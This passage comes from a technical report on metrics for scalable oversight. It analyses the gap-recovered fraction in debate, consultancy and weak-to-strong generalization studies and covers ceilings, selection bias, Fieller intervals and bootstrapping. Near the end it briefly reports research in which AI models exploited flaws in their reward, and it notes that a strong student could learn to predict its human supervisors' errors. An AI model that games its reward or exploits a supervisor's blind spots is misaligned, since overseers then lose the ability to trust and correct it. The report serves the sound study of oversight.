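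The two conditions also had different judges. After the consultancies, the researchers picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and reasoned well. Debate's advantage could therefore come partly from better or more practised judges.

The study offers no good ceiling below 100%. An informed judge would have read the scientific articles behind the labels, and no human judge did. The study also reports scores for model judges that followed debates on the same kind of claim. Models instructed to imitate the human participants reached 78.5%, and GPT-4o without such instructions reached 69.8%. Using these scores as ceilings gives the human judges an R of 0.45 and 1.05, respectively (computed here). But the models had no more access to the evidence than the people did, so these fractions compare two kinds of novice judge and do not measure how much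 of the available knowledge the debate conveyed.

The low R of 0.19 is not directly comparable with the 0.70 from the story experiment, although both use a perfect score as the ceiling. In a debate about a story, a debater can settle many questions with one verified quotation. In the debates about COVID-19, both sides could find a source to cite, and the judge could not check how reliable the sources were.

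Replacing the measured floor with chance would raise R for the COVID-19 debates from 0.19 to 0.40 (computed here), because the judges were already right 63% of the time. The same change lowers R when judges start below chance (50%), as they did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about a little-known scientific or technological topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text, raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a perfect score as the ceiling, R is 0.28 from the measured floor and 0.15 from chance (computed here).

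Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged in that study, at 51.25% before and 48.75% after. However, the debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group and finished only 9 points higher, so the difference in their gains, about 19 points, probably overstates the advantage of debate.

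## Weak models supervising strong ones: a trained model as the ceiling

Chat assistance and debate try to make the judge more accurate. Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, asked what happens if the supervisor stays weak and a stronger model learns from its labels. They replaced the human supervisor with a small language model, which made the experiments fast and let them measure the ceiling directly. The debate studies had not done this for their human judges.

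A strong model trained this way might copy its supervisor, mistakes included. But it may already have learned the relevant skill during pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. Imperfect labels might then be enough to get the model to use that skill, and it would do better than its supervisor.

### Three training runs

Each experiment needs a task with known answers and three rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training on one task.

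1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels. Its test accuracy is the floor. The small model then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels. Its test accuracy is the score to be explained.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

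PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

This is the same ratio as R, but F and A now describe different judges. F is the supervisor's score, which never improves, and A is the student's. A student that copied all of the supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0. A PGR of 1 means that the student scored as well after learning from faulty labels as it would have after learning from correct ones.

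The ceiling depends on the student model. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label training images for two stronger networks.

| Student | Supervisor (F) | Student (A) | Ceiling (C) | Reported PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 student was 3.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 student, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling, the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels, is much higher. Measured against ViT-B/8's ceiling, the ResNet-50 student would have closed only 22% of the gap (computed here).

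Changing the supervisor moves the floor in the same way. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on science questions, once with each of two supervisors. The weaker supervisor scored 64.7% and its student 77.9%. The stronger one scored 83.8% and its student 88.1%. The ceiling was 93.4% both times, so PGR was almost the same, 46% and 45%, even though the second student was 10 points more accurate.

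### Results on language, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students.

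The chess task was to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Larger students had a lower PGR on chess, the reverse of the language results.

PGR was lowest for reward models, which learn to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. PGR on this task was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues took the low PGR as a sign that ordinary training on human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models.

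They then tried other training methods, and an auxiliary confidence loss worked best on the language datasets. It trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current prediction, with the prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the prediction makes up as much as 75% of the mixture, so a confident student can keep its answer when the supervisor disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR across the datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

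Later results with the same loss were mixed. On yes-or-no reading questions, Lang and colleagues found that the loss lowered PGR from 4% to −11% with their weaker supervisor and raised it from 18% to 33% with the stronger one. The gap for the weaker supervisor was 25 points, so the negative value doesn't come from dividing by a tiny number.

PGR also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In a simpler experiment, they kept label accuracy the same but made the errors random, and the student did far better than its labels. Human errors are probably not random, and a future model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting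 them. The 2023 values could therefore overstate the PGR to expect with human supervisors.

### How the training method sets the ceiling

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". In practice, it is the score that one training procedure reached. On a subset of the language datasets, fine-tuning a strong model on correct labels gave an average accuracy of 82%. Training only a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, also on correct labels, gave 72%.

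The form of the training answers can matter even more. Shi and colleagues report a ceiling of 80.4% on grade-school mathematics when the answers included step-by-step reasoning and 30.9% when they gave only the result. Without the steps, the student also did slightly worse than its supervisor.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) deliberately uses a different ceiling, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it answers to imitate. The resulting fraction, called "reasoning gap recovered", measures how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning a less resource-intensive training method can provide. It is not comparable with a PGR whose ceiling comes from fine-tuning.

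When the test data differs from the training data, researchers also have to decide which of the two the ceiling's correct labels come from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on kinds of preference data that they did not train on. Students trained with the best method, ANCHOR, scored on average 5.45 points below a strong model trained on correct labels for the new kind of data. But a strong model trained on correct labels for the old kind also scored 5.22 points below that ceiling. Only about 0.2 points of the students' shortfall therefore came from weak supervision (computed here), and the rest came from the change of data. A single PGR would not separate the two.

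A student can also do worse than its supervisor when the data changes, which makes PGR negative. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), this happened on 11 of 19 sets of artificially corrupted images.

### What the strong model can do without the supervisor

A high PGR may partly reflect skills that are easy to elicit from the strong model in other ways. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven language tasks. Prompting gives the model instructions, with or without a few worked examples, and leaves the model itself unchanged. It worked poorly for most model sizes, but on many of the tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

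Accuracy dropped when the supervisor labelled the five examples instead, so faulty labels do harm in prompts too. Prompted this way, the largest students still matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting benefits from similar questions in the pretraining text. That text might contain no such examples for a superhuman skill.

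PGR does not measure how much the supervisor contributed, because its floor is the supervisor's score rather than the strong model's score before fine-tuning. On chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 30%, the strong model before fine-tuning 35%, and the ceiling model 60%. PGR is 10/40 = 0.25, because the student beat its supervisor. If the floor is instead the strong model's score before fine-tuning, the fraction is −5/25 = −0.20, because the training made the model worse.

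### Changes that raise the student and the ceiling together

A better training method often improves the ceiling model as well as the student. Burns and colleagues ran into this problem when they added generative fine-tuning for reward models. Before any training on preferences, the strong model learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the dataset, without labels showing which replies people preferred. This improved both the student and the ceiling model, which was trained on correct preferences.

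They therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra step. Even with the higher ceiling, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also rose when the supervisors received the step.

If the student gains s points and the ceiling gains c points while the floor stays put, the new value is

PGR′ = (A − F + s) / (C − F + c)

When c is positive, PGR rises whenever s/c is higher than the old PGR. If PGR starts at 0.10, the student needs only slightly more than a tenth of the ceiling's improvement to raise it. For example, suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 62% and the ceiling model 80%. A new method adds 2 points to the student's score and 4 to the ceiling's. PGR rises from 0.10 to 4/24, or about 0.17, although the student is now 20 points below the ceiling instead of 18. With the old ceiling, the same student would have a PGR of 0.20. Updating the ceiling prevents some of the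 exaggeration, but PGR can still rise while the student falls further behind the ceiling.

### Stopping training with the help of correct labels

During training on weak labels, a student's accuracy often rises at first and then falls as it learns the supervisor's errors. Anyone with correct test labels can stop training at the peak. This raises the student's score but not the supervisor's, so PGR goes up.

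The increase is misleading because the method uses correct labels, which weak supervision is supposed to lack. If those labels were available, the strong model could train on them directly. Measured accuracy also varies by chance during training, so the highest of many measurements is likely to overstate the model's true accuracy.

Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and use it only to show how much overfitting to the supervisor's errors hurts the student's performance. It added about 5 points to PGR for reward models. On the language datasets, it added 15 points compared with training to the end and 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest. Combined with generative fine-tuning, it raised PGR for reward models to 30–40%, but part of that improvement depends on the cheating and would not be available in practice.

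Choosing a method by its test results has a similar effect, even if nobody stops a training run early. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development. To limit the problem, they set aside GPT-4 and about half the language datasets until the methods were ready.

### Values above 1

The PGR of 126.83% that Shi and colleagues report is one of three values above 100% in their main results on mathematics problems.

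| Models and test | Supervisor | Best student | Ceiling | Reported PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, grade-school problems | 74.8% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 120.5% |
| Llama 3, competition problems | 23.8% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 121.3% |
| DeepSeek, grade-school problems | 48.4% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek, competition problems | 11.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 126.8% |

The researchers trained the ceiling model on the reference answers and the students on answers written by models. For each question, the supervisor wrote ten solutions, and the researchers kept the question only if enough of the solutions agreed. The trained student then wrote solutions to the discarded questions, and these went through the same filter before a final round of training. The student and the ceiling model therefore learned from different solutions and a different mix of questions, in addition to labels that differed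 in correctness.

The strong model could do better than its ceiling score, but that does not show that faulty labels are better than correct ones. Training the ceiling model on model-written solutions that all end in the correct answer would give a closer comparison.

Selection also contributed to the headline value. For DeepSeek on the competition problems, Shi and colleagues tried 13 combinations of filter settings for the two stages. PGR ranged from 73% to 127%, and they reported the highest as the headline value. They retested ten of the combinations on a larger set of 5,000 problems. Six of the ten had exceeded the ceiling on the original 500 problems, but only three did on the larger set. The setting that had scored 126.8% fell to 107.2%, and the best result on the larger set was 111%, which is still above the ceiling but by a smaller margin.

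### Theory in which PGR approaches 1

The student with the highest PGR in the table solved barely a fifth of the problems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference between PGR and absolute error precise in theory. It studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the second learns. The student has far more units than the supervisor. Error is measured as average squared error, on a scale where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

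The ceiling model's error cannot be less than zero, so whenever the student beats its supervisor,

PGR ≥ 1 − (student error / supervisor error)

Medvedev and colleagues prove that, for suitable tasks, the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's goes to zero as the supervisor grows, so PGR approaches 1. In one type of network, the student's error is roughly the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor error of 0.1 then gives a student error of about 0.01 and a PGR of at least 0.90, and a supervisor error of 0.01 gives a student error of about 0.0001 and a PGR of at least 0.99 (computed here, ignoring constant factors).

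The student gets these results only if training stops at the right time. It learns the main patterns in the labels early and most of the supervisor's errors late. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly and PGR falls to 0.

The supervisors in these examples are already good. The same paper proves that in such networks the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the supervisor's, so a poor supervisor cannot produce an excellent student. For a supervisor error of 0.5, the exact form of the bound gives a student error of at least 0.19. If the ceiling model made no errors, PGR could then be at most 0.62 (computed here). Whether large language models have a comparable limit is an open question.

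PGR also distinguishes poorly between students when it is close to 1. With a supervisor error of 0.01 and a ceiling error of zero, student errors of 0.001 and 0.0001 give PGRs of 0.90 and 0.99 (computed here). The second student's error is a tenth of the first's, but its PGR is only 0.09 higher. Medvedev and colleagues call PGR "not a fine enough measure" for this reason. They also construct a case in which PGR can be close to 1 while the errors of both student and supervisor stay above zero, however large the networks become.

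All of this assumes that the ceiling is above the floor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a theoretical setting where it is not. A strong model that starts from random values instead of pretraining learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, and does worse than the weak supervisor.

### The outperforming ratio

Training a weak supervisor takes some correct labels, and the strong model could have learned from those labels directly. PGR leaves this alternative out. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a measure that includes it:

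Outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on the small correctly labelled set / error of the student trained on weak labels

A ratio above 1 means the student did better than direct training. If the ratio is below 1, direct training is more accurate and needs less computation, so there is no reason to use the weak supervisor. The formula includes neither the supervisor's score nor the ceiling.

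The two measures can lead to different conclusions. The paper treats each model as a set of features, and the outcome depends on how many features the supervisor and the student share. The student inherits the supervisor's random errors in the shared features and averages most of them out in the others. In the paper's simulations, the supervisor has 200 features and the strong model has 100. The table applies the paper's formulas to 401 correct labels and 10,000 weak ones. All values are this report's own calculations. Errors are in multiples of the noise in the correct labels, and the values leave out the small error from features that the models lack.

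| Shared features | Supervisor error | Student error | Direct training error | Ceiling error | PGR | Outperforming ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 5.6 |

With 90 shared features, the student recovers more than half of the gap, but the strong model would have done better with the 401 correct labels alone. With 10 shared features, the weak labels are clearly worth using, although in the paper's simulations direct training eventually overtook the student as the number of correct labels grew.

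## Replication on 25 datasets: what happens when the gap is small

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments of Burns and colleagues with models that anyone can download. Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, supervised Llama 3 8B, with eight billion. The group used the 22 original datasets, one of them in two versions (science questions with and without supporting text), and added two more, for a total of 25.

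EleutherAI measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On four datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling was less than 0.001. For example, with a supervisor at 0.9994 and a ceiling at 0.9998, a student at 0.9996 would have a PGR of 0.5 and a student at 0.9992 a PGR of −0.5. EleutherAI left these four datasets out of its other results. On the remaining 21, the student always beat its supervisor.

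In one set of experiments, the group trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations, and some PGRs were still so low that it cut them off the chart. Small gaps may not be the reason, since these classifiers did badly on many datasets, but you can't tell from a PGR alone whether the score was very poor or the gap was very small. When the group compared settings for the classifiers, it plotted their AUC minus that of the weak labels, which doesn't require dividing by the gap.

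The group also tested the confidence loss, which had greatly raised PGR for OpenAI's largest students. Training with this loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. A one-sided paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its variability across datasets, gave p = 0.135. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only how the differences rank by size, gave p = 0.079. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a benefit was weak.

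Counting wins gives a stronger result. If the two methods were equally good, the confidence loss would win on 16 or more of 21 datasets only 1.3% of the time (computed here). That percentage is probably a little too low, because the datasets are not fully independent. The evidence weakens as the test gives more weight to the size of each difference, as it would if the confidence loss had many small wins and a few large defeats. Dividing by the gap cannot change which method wins on a dataset, but it makes wins and defeats look larger where the gap is small.

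### How errors in the three scores combine

A measured score differs from its true value by chance, because another sample of questions or judges would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of that difference, and the variance is its square. The effect on R follows from its definition. If the three scores are off by small amounts a, c and f, then

change in R ≈ [a − R·c − (1 − R)·f] / G

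When the three errors are independent, their variances add after squaring the weights:

Var(R) ≈ [Var(A) + R²·Var(C) + (1 − R)²·Var(F)] / G²

The assisted score appears only in the numerator of R, so an error in it changes R by that error divided by the gap. A ceiling that is too high makes the gap too large and R too small, by an amount proportional to R. If the assistance achieved nothing, R is 0 whatever the ceiling, so an error in the ceiling has no effect.

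The floor enters both the gain and the gap. If it is one point too high, both shrink by a point. The smaller gain lowers R, while the smaller gap raises R when the gain is positive, so the effects partly offset each other. An error in the floor therefore changes R by about 1 − R times as much as an equal error in the assisted score. The two errors matter equally at R = 0, and the floor's error cancels at R = 1. This is why the debate result of 0.97 hardly moved when the human floor changed by five points.

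Dividing by G² has the largest effect on the standard error of R, which doubles when the gap is halved, even if the three scores are as precise as before.

For a score p based on n independent right-or-wrong judgments, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Take 400 judgments per score, with F = 0.60, A = 0.68 and C = 0.90. R is 0.08/0.30 = 0.27, and

Var(R) ≈ [0.000544 + 0.071 × 0.000225 + 0.538 × 0.000600] / 0.30² ≈ 0.0098

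The standard error is the square root, about 0.10. Now raise the floor to 0.85 and the assisted score to 0.863. R is almost the same, at 0.013/0.05 = 0.26, but

Var(R) ≈ [0.000296 + 0.068 × 0.000225 + 0.548 × 0.000319] / 0.05² ≈ 0.194

The standard error of R is now about 0.44. The assisted score is more precise than before, with a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 2.3, because scores near 100% vary less, but the narrow gap more than cancels that advantage. Bringing the standard error of R back to 0.10 would take about 7,900 judgments per score (computed here).

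### Fieller's interval

For the narrow gap, the usual 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate) runs from −0.60 to 1.12. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that errors are small compared with the gap. The measured gap is 5 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the true gap could easily be 2 points or 8.

The statistician Edgar Fieller found a better method in a series of papers between 1932 and 1954. It tests every possible value of the fraction in turn. If the true fraction is r, the true gain equals r times the true gap, so (A − F) − r(C − F) should be zero apart from chance. The confidence set contains every r for which that difference is within 1.96 of its own standard errors:

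[(A − F) − r(C − F)]² ≤ 1.96² × [Var(A) + r²·Var(C) + (1 − r)²·Var(F)]

This test does not divide by the gap. For very large r, the left side grows like r²G² and the right side like r² × 1.96² × [Var(C) + Var(F)]. If the gap is more than 1.96 times its standard error, the left side eventually becomes larger and the test rejects extreme values. If the gap is smaller than that, the right side stays larger and the test cannot reject even a fraction as large as one million, so the set is unbounded.

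The next table compares the two methods with 400 independent judgments per score. All values are computed here.

| F | A | C | R | Gap divided by its standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Fieller's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 10.4 | 0.07 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.863 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 2.1 | −0.60 to 1.12 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| 0.86 | 0.871 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 1.7 | −0.77 to 1.32 | Every number |

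With the wide gap, the methods give nearly the same interval. In the last row, the approximation still gives an ordinary-looking interval, even though the data do not constrain R at this confidence level.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain the method with a drawing. Put the gap on the horizontal axis and the gain on the vertical axis, so that R is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. Draw an ellipse around the point to show the uncertainty in both directions. The confidence set contains the slope of every line through the origin that touches the ellipse.

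- If the ellipse lies entirely to one side of the vertical axis, the slopes form a normal interval.
- If it crosses the vertical axis but does not contain the origin, the gap could be zero or have either sign. Very large positive and negative slopes are both possible, and only a band of values in between is excluded.
- If it contains the origin, gain and gap could both be zero, and any slope is possible.

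The 2022 sandwiching experiment gives an example of the excluded band. With the unassisted group vote as the floor and the model's best score as the ceiling, R on MMLU was −30. Fieller's 95% set, computed here by treating the model's score as exact and the votes on 100 questions as independent, contains all values below 0.05 and all values above 2.07. The data exclude most of the range where R would normally lie, and they do not determine its sign.

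*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) reviews a mathematical result showing that if a method always gives a finite interval, its intervals may contain the true ratio far less often than the stated confidence level. Many people prefer such methods because they find unbounded sets strange, but this result rules them out as a general solution. In one published example with a denominator barely distinguishable from zero, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method Franz tried put it below 10. His simulations suggest that the approximation is safe for 95% intervals if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator. The wide gap above easily meets this condition, with a standard error of a tenth of its size, but the 5-point gap does not, because its standard error is 47% of its size.

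### When several judges answer the same questions

The calculations so far assume independent judgments, which few experiments provide. In the 2022 experiment, each of four participants answered all 100 questions in a condition. If a question is unusually hard, all four may miss it, so their 400 answers contain less information than answers to 400 different questions would.

The effect on the individual MMLU result can be bracketed. The scores reported by Bowman and colleagues were F = 0.572 and A = 0.754, and the expert estimate was 0.90. Taking the ceiling as known removes the term for Var(C). If the participants' errors were unrelated, each score would rest on 400 independent judgments:

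Var(R) ≈ [0.000464 + 0.198 × 0.000612] / 0.328² ≈ 0.0054

If the four judges' errors were independent, the standard error would be about 0.07. If all four erred on the same questions, each score would rest on 100 independent judgments, and the standard error would double to about 0.15. The 95% interval for R = 0.55 therefore lies somewhere between 0.41–0.70, for independent errors, and 0.27–0.84, for fully shared errors (all figures computed for this report). The approximation is safe because the gap is at least six times its standard error in either case.

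The group votes suggest that the truth is between these extremes. Pooling answers raised the unassisted score, which couldn't have happened if everyone had missed the same questions. It raised the assisted score much less, so participants who used the same assistant may have shared more of their errors. That matters because the assisted score contributes about four-fifths of the variance. The interval still doesn't include any error in the expert estimate.

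Bootstrapping accounts for judgments that share a question without needing a formula. A researcher resamples the original questions with replacement, keeping all the judgments on each question together, and recalculates F, A, C and R. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much R varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question do not give independent results. Ignoring such grouping can seriously understate uncertainty. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations, standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as those that do not.

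Resampling questions shows how much R might change with other questions of the same kind, but it keeps the same judges. To learn how R might change with other people, the researcher has to resample judges, keeping all of each judge's answers together. Four participants are too few for this, because only 35 different combinations are possible and one draw in 64 consists of the same person four times (computed here). When the judge is a trained model, the equivalent of resampling judges is to repeat the training with different random seeds.

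A standard bootstrap also fails when the gap is close to zero, because it always gives a finite interval. Franz recommends a version by J. T. Gene Hwang, which bootstraps the standardized difference in Fieller's test instead of R and then solves for r in the same way. Hwang's version can produce unbounded sets and does not require normally distributed scores.

### Measuring all three scores on the same questions

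Using the same questions across conditions helps because the weights in the formula for the change in R, which are 1, −R and −(1 − R), add up to zero. If an easy sample raises the floor, the assisted score and the ceiling by the same amount, R does not change. The 2022 experiment could not benefit from this because it used separate questions with and without the assistant and took its ceiling from elsewhere.

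For the same reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models by their differences on each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller when researchers pair results by question and average over each model's repeated answers.

In the 5-point example, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of scores would cut the standard error of R from 0.44 to 0.31 and that of the gap to about a third of the gap (both computed here), which barely meets Franz's rule. Pairing makes a narrow gap easier to measure, but an R of 0.26 with a standard error of 0.31 still can't show whether the assistance helped.

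Pairing is harder with people than with models, because someone who has discussed a question with an assistant cannot answer it again as if for the first time. Researchers can ask each judge to answer before and after getting help, as in the COVID-19 debates. They can also have some judges answer each question with help and others answer it without, which pairs the questions but not the people.

### A minimum gap and the bias from choosing tasks

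One remedy is to report R only for tasks whose gap exceeds a minimum. Based on Franz's rule, this minimum could be three standard errors of the gap. Researchers can calculate a safe value before they collect data, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. With n independent judgments each for the floor and the ceiling, three standard errors are at most 3 × √(0.5/n), which is 10.6 points when n is 400 and 21.2 points when n is 100 (computed here).

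A similar rule applies to clinical trials that compare a new treatment (like the assisted score) with both a placebo (the floor) and an established treatment (the ceiling). *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* requires the established treatment to beat the placebo by more than a set margin. Otherwise the trial may be unable to detect differences between treatments, and a new treatment that matches the established one may be no better than a placebo. In *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials*, the margin is normally a share, often half or less, of the effect found in earlier studies, so it does not depend on the trial's own results.

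Applying the minimum gap to the same scores used to calculate R biases the result. Suppose a team tests many tasks, all with true scores of F = 0.85, A = 0.863 and C = 0.90, and collects 400 independent judgments per score. The team keeps only tasks with an observed gap of at least 7 points. About a fifth of the tasks pass by chance, and their average observed gap is 8.3 points instead of 5. Of the extra 3.3 points, 1.4 come from ceilings that were measured too high and 1.9 from floors that were measured too low. The low floors also raise the average gain from 1.3 points to 3.2. Dividing the average gain by the average gap gives 0.39, although the true fraction is 0.26. If the assistance had no effect, the same selection would give 0.23 (all computed here).

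When the errors are independent, selecting large observed gaps pulls R towards the floor's share of the gap's variance, Var(F) / [Var(C) + Var(F)], which is 0.59 in the example. This share depends only on how precisely the researchers measured the two reference scores. It is 1 if the ceiling is a perfect score, which has no sampling error, and 0 if the floor is chance. Selection raises R if the true fraction is below this share and lowers it if the true fraction is above. In the example, it raises R from a true value of 0.26 to 0.39, but it would lower R from a true value of 0.80 to about 0.71 (computed here).

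Some rules implicitly select on the observed gap. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling model. That is correct, but a task with no true gap will still show a small positive one about half the time and pass. Reporting R only when its Fieller interval is bounded has a similar flaw. Franz notes that the intervals that pass this filter can contain the true ratio far less often than 95% of the time.

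EleutherAI's exclusion is less open to this bias, since no gap could exceed 0.001 on the datasets it dropped. But the rule removes only datasets that are almost perfectly solved. It would keep a dataset on which all three models scored about 0.95, even if their scores differed by only 0.002.

Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing tasks based on one set of data, such as a pilot study or half of the questions, and calculating R from separate data. They can also choose the models to ensure a large gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, picked a supervisor and a student partly because they differed substantially in performance. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) advises researchers to state their inclusion rule and show how the results change when they vary it. In one of the fifteen languages it studied, changing which inputs were included moved a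 comparison from −0.047 to −0.002.

A properly chosen minimum gap makes the interval trustworthy, but the interval can still be wide. With a ceiling of 0.90, a gap of 10.6 points and 400 judgments per score, an R of 0.27 would have a standard error of about 0.23 (computed here).

### Raw scores and pooled gaps

Reporting F, A and C with the number of judgments behind each avoids the division. In the 5-point example, the gain is 1.3 points with a 95% interval of −3.6 to 6.2 (computed here), so readers can see that the assistance may not have helped. They can also substitute another ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reported test accuracy instead of PGR in its main text, after finding that differences in PGR between its weak models gave no meaningful insight.

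Health economists face the same problem when they divide the extra cost of a treatment by its extra benefit. When the benefit is close to zero, *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* recommends graphing the joint uncertainty of the two differences rather than relying on an interval for their ratio. Here, that means plotting gain against gap with the uncertainty ellipse around each point. The plot keeps all the information but does not give the single number that makes R attractive for comparing tasks.

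Pooling keeps a single number by dividing the total gain across several tasks by the total gap. Combining the 30-point and 5-point examples gives (8 + 1.3) / (30 + 5) = 0.27, with a standard error of 0.11. The plain average of the two fractions is almost the same, but its standard error is 0.23 because it gives the imprecise fraction as much weight as the precise one (all computed here).

Averaging over more tasks does not necessarily fix this. Franz points out that if gains and gaps both vary around zero, the average of many ratios can be as erratic as a single ratio. Burns and colleagues used the median PGR across datasets, which prevents a few extreme values from dominating. A pooled fraction has a different limitation because it weights each task by the size of its gap. In the two-task example, the 30-point task supplies 86% of the total gap, so we learn very little from the pooled fraction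 about whether the assistance worked on the other task.

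## Nine tasks with model judges: comparing fractions across tasks

A pooled fraction adds the gaps from different tasks, which makes sense only if those gaps measure the same kind of thing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which had an informed-judge ceiling.

In most earlier debate experiments, the debaters could read a story that was hidden from the judge. The team at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether debate also helps a judge that sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. They drew 128 questions from each task and reduced every question to two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the four language models in the study, played the debaters and consultants, and all four served as judges.

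| Type of task | Tasks | Hidden from the judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation | The article or explanation | 88% |
| Closed | MMLU; GSM8K (grade-school mathematics); PrOntoQA (logic puzzles); TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers); GPQA without the explanation | Nothing | 84% |
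| Multimodal | MMMU (college-level questions with images) | Nothing | 71% |

On the extractive tasks, the 88% is the model's accuracy with the article in view.

Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate compared much less favourably with a judge answering alone.

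| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the multimodal task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could attempt, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the results from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. These two judges gained little or nothing on closed tasks. One p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons is modest evidence of a benefit.

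These models are now several generations old, but results without a hidden text are still mixed. When Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each other, accuracy rose with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell with Claude Sonnet 4. Kenton and colleagues also left open what happens when models train on the judge's verdicts. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained this way exploited flaws in their reward less often than models given standard training on AI feedback.

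### Missing and unlike ceilings

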